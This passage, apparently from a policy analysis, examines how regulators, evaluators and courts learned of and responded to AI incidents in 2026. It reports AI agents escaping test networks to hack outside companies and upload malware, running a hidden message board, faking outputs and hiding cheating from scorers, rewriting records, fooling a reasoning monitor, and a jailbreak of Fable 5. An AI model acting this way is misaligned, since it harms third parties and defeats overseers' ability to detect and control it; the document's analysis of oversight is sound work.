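### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. On 14 August the company published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the report still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because Anthropic's best tests were no longer hard enough for its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) highlighted the company's claim that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

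Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

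The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at 2, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

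In Anthropic's defence, the public sentence matched its central estimate, and a company that expects its estimate to be too high has some reason to round down. But the report left out the doubt at the one point where it could have triggered the policy. METR's correction came twelve weeks later, which would amount to nearly six months of ordinary progress if progress were running at double speed. Earlier that week, Cotra notes, Anthropic had told investors it might soon meet the threshold.

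The correction also depended on a reader having both versions. In its review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) had accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. It objected that a staff survey had too few respondents and vague answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An official with only a short summary would have little chance of catching a mistake like that.

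### An evaluator with no powers

METR completed the first two of the four steps. It learned that research was accelerating and judged that the public account had understated the acceleration. After that, the only decision it could make for itself was what to publish. It was there at Anthropic's invitation and couldn't order the company to slow down, to correct the risk report or to keep a model away from staff.

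Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and received an offer, but declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

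Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the company and powerless if Anthropic withdraws its permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant could not ordinarily audit people they had lived with or dated.

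The argument about power is right, but the one about closeness has weakened since Gyges made it in September, because METR later contradicted Anthropic's risk report in public and complained about the redactions. Mowshowitz adds that the team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so it was not merely confirming its own forecast. Still, evaluators who are friendly with a developer's staff may find it easier to correct the staff's calculations than to say that the staff have lost control of the company.

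The terms have since improved somewhat. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that METR staff were getting access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says six METR employees have company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their findings and may redact only within agreed categories, though it decides what belongs in them. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank examiner represents an agency that can give the bank orders, and METR has no such power over Anthropic. Anthropic aimed to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

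### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator with fifteen interviews depends on what the interviewees feel free to say. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". As AP reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

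The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can be assigned to brief an evaluator and still send something that a policy forbids. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people outside the safety teams. Without those, the case is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. It is stronger evidence about how risky employees now think it is to speak frankly with an evaluator, since colleagues who can't tell what the policy forbids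 will probably share much less than it allows.

California's whistleblower law does not cover reports to a private evaluator. If a developer welcomed evaluators but left its staff unsure what they could share, it would get much of the credit for openness with less of the risk.

### Which evidence an AI-run developer could shape

METR's methods suit a developer that is basically honest. METR got most of its evidence from Anthropic, and at an AI-run developer much of that evidence would come from the AI.

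| Evidence | Who or what produces it | What an outsider could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models | The company's testing systems | Fresh tests, if the company releases the model or shares it |
| Training compute | The company's logs | Bills from chip and cloud suppliers |
| Forecasts and analyses of the speed-up | Staff and their models | Later results |
| Staff polls | Employees | Very little |
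| Interviews | Employees | Other employees' accounts |
| Scores of public models | Developers and outside testers | Anyone's repeat of the test |

The compute figures are among the easier ones to check, because a supplier has its own reasons to keep accurate bills. But a bill shows how much computing a company bought, not how the company used it, so it would not have replaced the check that Anthropic dropped. The scores of unreleased models are harder to verify, and METR had only the results. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said at a conference in October that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights, EconoTimes reports.

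Employees are harder for AI to control, but they increasingly rely on it for what they know. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the company as a whole had become only about twice as fast. The staff were presumably sincere, but while they can see how quickly an agent finishes a task, they can't see whether the experiment was worth running. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August agents were already working several hours for each hour an employee worked, so an interviewer would increasingly hear second-hand accounts of the agents' work.

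The analysis can also depend on the developer's own models. METR used Anthropic's tokens to process Anthropic's data, and dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the graph. This is harmless if the models are honest, and anyone can repeat a simple plot by hand. But an evaluator investigating whether a developer's AI could be trusted would be wiser to use a different company's model and have people redo the most important calculations.

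In its eleven weeks, METR also answered a question about speed, but fast development doesn't imply that a developer's models are misaligned. Jurkovic and colleagues did address misalignment in their October review, which they called relatively lightweight. Misalignment, the question that matters most for an AI-run developer, was therefore investigated less thoroughly than speed.

Evaluators can rely less on a company's records if they run their own tests. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks probing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in actual use, but METR has not verified the fixes.

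## How the 2026 break-ins by AI models under test came to light

METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it, but a company that a model has broken into can read its own logs without anyone's permission. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests of how well the models can hack. Developers run these tests with some safeguards switched off, and the models are supposed to stay inside a closed practice network. How people found out that the models had left that network is some of the best evidence available on the first of the four steps, learning of a problem.

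### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while trying to cheat on a test. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped them, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first announcement. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to its local police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face told the public about the break-in on 16 July.

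OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI flagged agents' activity inside its own network, which at first seemed unrelated. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff then found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and called Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack from the server name, but the source was established by comparing the two companies' records.

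OpenAI could have intervened much earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an unauthorised message board, where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June an alert led investigators to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed the tests two days later. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In most cases, OpenAI's staff had the evidence but did not judge the problem serious.

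OpenAI also took a while to switch the models off. It stopped the test on 20 July and believed by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of unreleased models, but on 29 July it found another version still running. This happened even though the company's managers wanted the models off and its staff were free to look for them.

### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. They notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations they managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

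In one of the three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. PyPI's automatic defences removed it as ordinary malware after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own later search.

That search also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic's staff found in August while collecting material to share with METR. They included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR had therefore helped to uncover the break-in before reading any transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had separately reported an incident from its own work with Mythos 5 on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and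 security efforts* (2026). In that incident, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

All four of Anthropic's cases took place in tests built by Irregular, a security company that also ran tests for Meta and Google. About a week after Anthropic's disclosure, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. The Associated Press timeline published by ABC News as *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) omits the date of that break-in, who noticed it, and when the victim learned of it.

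Google's models entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified the relevant laboratories in late July. Google said it had contacted those affected, but Sabin does not say when. Google confirmed the incidents publicly only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure.

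Google may have been right about the law. California's duty to report mostly depends on someone being hurt, and none of the companies reported an injury. Data breach laws generally require whoever held the data to give notice, which they can't do if they don't know about the breach. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's first announcement mentions a report to the police or a regulator, and it is still unclear whether any law required one.

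The dates suggest that these discoveries were connected. Hugging Face made its announcement first, OpenAI followed, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular warned other laboratories in the same few days, so Anthropic's search probably also brought Google's case to light. OpenAI's own alarm would have revealed something on 19 July in any case. But OpenAI probably would not have gone public within two days if Hugging Face had not already published its part of the story, because OpenAI had recently kept quiet about another matter.

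### The wiki, the portal and the government websites

On 4 September four outside researchers published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to read the internet without writing on it, but had found a way to swap answers to test questions on the wiki. By 19 June the wiki's administrator was deleting their pages, presumably as spam. An agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

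The wiki's first visits from addresses linked to OpenAI came on 21 June, and the agents' posts almost stopped the next day. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had discovered the activity and intervened. If so, OpenAI said nothing publicly for the 75 days before the researchers published. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reported that the case led OpenAI to admit its incident reporting needed to improve.

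More incidents came to light in the second half of September. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics on 18 June, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held no personal records. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign of a compromise. On the same day Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. ABC News reports that OpenAI announced a day later that it was pausing training of its most advanced models.

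| Incident | When | Who first noticed | Who told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The victim | The victim, then OpenAI | 3 days, or 8 until OpenAI's role was public |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic | Anthropic | Over 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January | Anthropic | Anthropic | About 8 months |
| Meta: one company | No public date | Unclear | Meta | Unknown |
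| Google: three companies | May | Unclear; Irregular told the laboratories | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry | About 4 months |
| OpenAI: German-language wiki | From 24 May | The wiki's administrator | Outside researchers | Over 3 months |
| OpenAI: Australian portal | 18 June | Unclear | Australia's prime minister | About 3 months |

### What Anthropic concluded about its models

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they seemed to mistake real targets for part of the exercise. In its September assessment Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It conceded that it had been too confident about what Claude believed, because its only evidence was Claude's own account.

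The assessment describes two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Mythos 5 was the worst case. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, so researchers reran it from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

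Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic took some encouragement from this in July, but when researchers later reran the episode, the model kept attacking in most runs.

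Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four cases, although it had examined the fourth only briefly. METR has since agreed to investigate all four. It will have wide access to transcripts, and employees will be free to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

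### Why the absence of concealment settles little

Anthropic found these cases by searching transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. This works well when the model leaves an honest record. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a search catches 90% of the break-ins a model left in plain view but only 5% of those it tried to hide. The chance of missing four more open break-ins would be $0.1^4$, or one in ten thousand, while the chance of missing four hidden ones would be $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$. Anthropic's first search caught only three of four open cases, but the search is still good evidence that there were few other open break-ins. It provides almost no evidence about hidden ones.

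Claude also did much of the searching, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out of 481 million. This was the only practical way to read so many. The method evidently finds honest mistakes, but it would be much less useful if Claude itself were under suspicion.

A model can get past a monitor without hiding anything. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

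*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes METR and Redwood Research's examination of about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's agents. The agents had worked together to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. More than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that the agents had deliberately faked, in what looked like easily spotted trials of the technique. The agents also tried to rewrite the records afterwards, but the investigators did not see them change the original copies.

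This offers some reassurance about the agents' motives but very little about their ability. The records survived because the agents could not alter the master copy, but at a developer run by its own AI, agents would maintain that copy. By agreement with OpenAI, the investigation covered only the agents' conduct around the attack, almost entirely in the week of 7 to 13 July. It did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own inquiry had worked. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found these limits more frightening than the incident.

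### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was the main American regulator to respond. It opened an investigation that summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). State attorneys general are conducting a parallel inquiry into OpenAI.

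The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. This power is broad enough that the FTC didn't have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

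A subpoena is much better than the confidential summaries California receives, because the FTC chooses what to ask for and can compare executives' testimony with company documents. But consumer law is an awkward fit for the underlying problem. The obvious case against a developer is that it overstated its safeguards to customers. If a developer promised customers nothing about its unreleased models, the FTC would have a much weaker case, however badly those models behaved. And executives at an AI-run developer could testify truthfully that they knew of no problem. To investigate further, the FTC would need the original logs and its own technical staff to read them.

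### Did outsiders find out, or did the companies tell them?

These events can be read fairly hopefully. Hugging Face caught the attack within days without OpenAI's help. A few researchers found the wiki from public records, and a newspaper got Google to confirm what it had not disclosed. After one company admitted what had happened, others searched their files. Within months a regulator was demanding documents, and none of this had required a statute written for AI.

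The less hopeful account fits more of the cases. Hugging Face is the only company among the victims known to have noticed a break-in by itself, and it is an AI company with a security team and its own models to help investigate. Two of Anthropic's three original victims did not know they had been broken into. The public learned of most of the other incidents after three months or more, often because the developer had told somebody. Some developers said nothing for weeks after they knew, even though they were run by people who had no wish to hide a rogue model.

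The hopeful account is still right that evidence on other people's computers is hard for a developer to erase. In Ngo's scenario, a misaligned model that copied itself to outside servers would risk leaving evidence that somebody might find. But it could also tamper with its successor's training data or weaken the company's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems, so there would be no outside victim to notice.

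## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's newest models offline

The FTC's investigation of the break-ins has taken months. By contrast, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on a Friday afternoon in June 2026, and within five hours the company had withdrawn its two newest models from every customer in the world.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

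Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government then heard about the jailbreak almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a Thursday call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

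Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor and left the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

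The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, in any country, access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but it did not think this process met that standard.

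Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington by Sunday, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had meanwhile trained a new *classifier*, a small AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and computing power for testing them.

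### The disputed evidence

David Sacks, an administration adviser, argued that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Another official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

The jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting by *The Washington Post* that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations to use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic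 linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connected the order to this concern, but an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised it in their talks about the jailbreak.

Anthropic argued in its defence that the technique mostly consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings.

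Anthropic has the stronger public case on whether this jailbreak gave hackers anything new, though it supplied most of the evidence itself. The government may have had other evidence that it kept secret. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks (S&P Global (2026)). When asked whether the bureau had done this evaluation itself, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers at that centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, even before the new classifier.

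### Why a letter was enough

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau privately tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. The bureau doesn't have to publish a draft, invite comments or hold a hearing. Kessler said that it also doesn't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The bureau had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. A company that ignores one risks criminal and civil penalties.

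The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the *deemed export* rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not cover permanent residents.

Lawyers doubt that the deemed export rule covers somebody who only types questions into a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that reading "a considerable stretch". A customer receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could reply that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. But the rule exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work out the source code from it. The letter also applied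 a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, to foreigners from every country.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and thought the legal theory at least plausible. But he pointed out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which would be odd if existing law already covered such access.

Despite these doubts, Anthropic complied with the order first and argued against it afterwards. Another party, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. A government can therefore keep a cooperative company's models offline for more than two weeks on uncertain legal authority. An AI-run developer might be less cooperative, and its lawyers would have many grounds for contesting such an order.

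### What could continue inside Anthropic

The order restricted internal use. Anthropic stopped its foreign employees from using the two models, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* confirms. It is less clear whether its American employees kept access. The company's 12 June statement refers in one place to disabling the models for "all our customers" and in another to removing access for "all users", which might include staff. The licence requirement did not oblige Anthropic to cut off Americans.

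The order also covered only two named models. Anthropic could go on using all its others, presumably including any unreleased successor, until the department sent another letter. The deemed export rule depends on a person's nationality, which an AI agent doesn't have. If one copy of Mythos 5 instructs another in an American data centre, and no foreigner is involved, there seems to be no export.

At an AI-run developer, the same order could therefore do harm by sending home some of the people most likely to notice a problem while leaving the agents working. Rozenshtein similarly argued that controls on Anthropic's weights could exclude researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them must be citizens or permanent residents,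 whom the rule doesn't affect, but a laboratory could still lose a good part of its staff overnight.

Other federal powers do not fill the gap.

| Power | What it restricts | Likely effect on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Access by foreign nationals | Excludes some staff, but not Americans or AI agents |
| Economic sanctions law | Dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Little, if the company uses its own model at home |
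| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing; it invites developers to share models before release | None unless the company agrees |
| Supply-chain designation | Use of a company's products by the military and its contractors | None |

The state reporting laws don't let officials suspend a model either. Congress could create that power, and Rozenshtein argues that it should at least set standards and a procedure for switching models off. In an essay published days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for a government power to "block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. If a law granting that power used California's definition of deployment, it would not cover a model used only inside the company.

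### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The government was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they could not agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan write that no American business had received this label before. The label bars the armed forces from using Claude and defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

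Anthropic sued over the designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

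This second power is a weak check on an AI-run developer. It takes away some of the company's customers, but Anthropic kept growing quickly without the Pentagon's business. The majority's reasoning also doesn't fit a takeover, because the judges worried that a company's managers had too much control over its models, and at an AI-run developer they would have too little. Officials who see a developer mainly as an unreliable supplier may not look for that problem.

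### Stopping work that customers can't see

The June order supports the view that the state would prevail over a dangerous developer. The four steps from Jassy's call to the shutdown took about a day and a half. Neither the founders' votes nor the company's money delayed the order, and officials acted on evidence that many experts thought thin.

Each step would be harder if the danger came from work inside the company. Amazon found the jailbreak because it could use the product, but it could not have tested a model that Anthropic kept internal. Officials also already understood the danger, because they had worried for months about foreign hackers using Mythos. They were slower to act on the models' own misconduct; the main American response to the summer's break-ins was the FTC's investigation. A report that AI agents were choosing a laboratory's experiments would probably sound less urgent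 than foreign hacking or the break-ins.

The biggest difference is in carrying out the order. In June, Anthropic's own staff switched off public access, and any customer who tried to use Fable 5 could see that it was gone. But nobody outside a company can see whether its internal copies are still running, and even the company may be wrong about that, as OpenAI was after the Hugging Face break-in.

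The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the order, argues that export controls work only at physical chokepoints, where inspectors can track goods by serial number. Anyone with access can copy model weights, which have no serial numbers, but the chips that run them have serial numbers and sit in large buildings with electricity meters. An official who wanted to stop internal work would therefore do better to go to the data centre than to write to the chief executive. The official would need a legal right to enter, a list of every site, and engineers who could disconnect the machines and check that they stayed disconnected. Most of this would have to be ready beforehand, because an AI-run developer that received a letter at 5:21 p.m. could copy its weights elsewhere that evening.

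Just Security recommends that laboratories log everything their staff ask internal models and every answer, so they can show that no foreign employee has received controlled information. An inspector could use the same log to see what the models had been doing, if it also covered the agents' work and somebody outside the company kept a copy.

### Mistaken and vindictive orders

A government that can stop a developer quickly will sometimes stop the wrong one. Suppose that officials think there is a probability $p$ that a company's AI is out of control. Let $C$ be the cost of halting a harmless company and $L$ the loss from failing to halt a dangerous one. A halt is worthwhile on average when $pL$ exceeds $(1-p)C$, or when

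$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}.$$

If a mistaken halt costs \$5 billion and a missed takeover costs \$500 billion, officials should act once $p$ passes about 1%. Halting all of a company's internal work might cost ten times as much, which would raise the threshold to about 9%. The amounts are invented, but similar ones would also justify acting on a low probability. Officials who acted at exactly 1% would be wrong 99 times out of 100, so they could be acting sensibly and still look reckless to the companies they stopped.

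This also makes it hard to tell a cautious order from a vindictive one. In June there were grounds for suspicion. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated that weekend by writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out (Fortune (2026)). The government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. An official said this was because no other model reached the level of Mythos, but Anthropic's tests suggest that this jailbreak didn't need a model of that level. On the other hand, the department lifted the controls after 18 days, though a purely vindictive administration could have kept them, and Anthropic's concessions were mostly about security.

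Politicians of both parties disliked the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler seemed to regard the threat as useful, telling the committee that companies now knew the bureau had tools if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models.

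Fear of such letters may make developers more careful, but it could also discourage outsiders from reporting what they find. Amazon told the government about a flaw in a model it had helped fund, and its staff then lost access to that model. Some of them joked that their company had "snitched". The next investor or supplier to notice a problem may decide to tell only the developer. If the developer is run by its own AI, that could mean telling the AI.

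## Lawsuits and directors' duties: what a court could order

Unlike the officials behind the June order, a judge cannot act until somebody sues, but almost anyone with a legal claim can sue. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop five leading AI companies from building more advanced models.

### The nonprofits' case

Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

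The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a court can stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A private plaintiff who wins can get such an order, and sometimes the return of money, but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two are recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

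Development happens before release, so an order against it would cover internal work, which the June letter barely addressed. That makes the suit unusually relevant to an AI-run developer, but the plaintiffs may not be able to bring it. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. They have a reasonable chance of meeting the requirement, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time fighting an insurer's policy.

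Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) combines recent incidents with the companies' own warnings. The incidents include the Hugging Face break-in and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors, two days before the suit, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

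The warnings may be easier to use in court than the incidents. The plaintiffs take many of the incidents from newspapers, and judges treat a news report as *hearsay*, a statement made outside court by someone the other side cannot question. A plaintiff can usually use a company's own statements against it, so the passage from Anthropic's prospectus would be hard to exclude. But an executive who says AI might cause a disaster has not admitted that any particular training run breaks the law.

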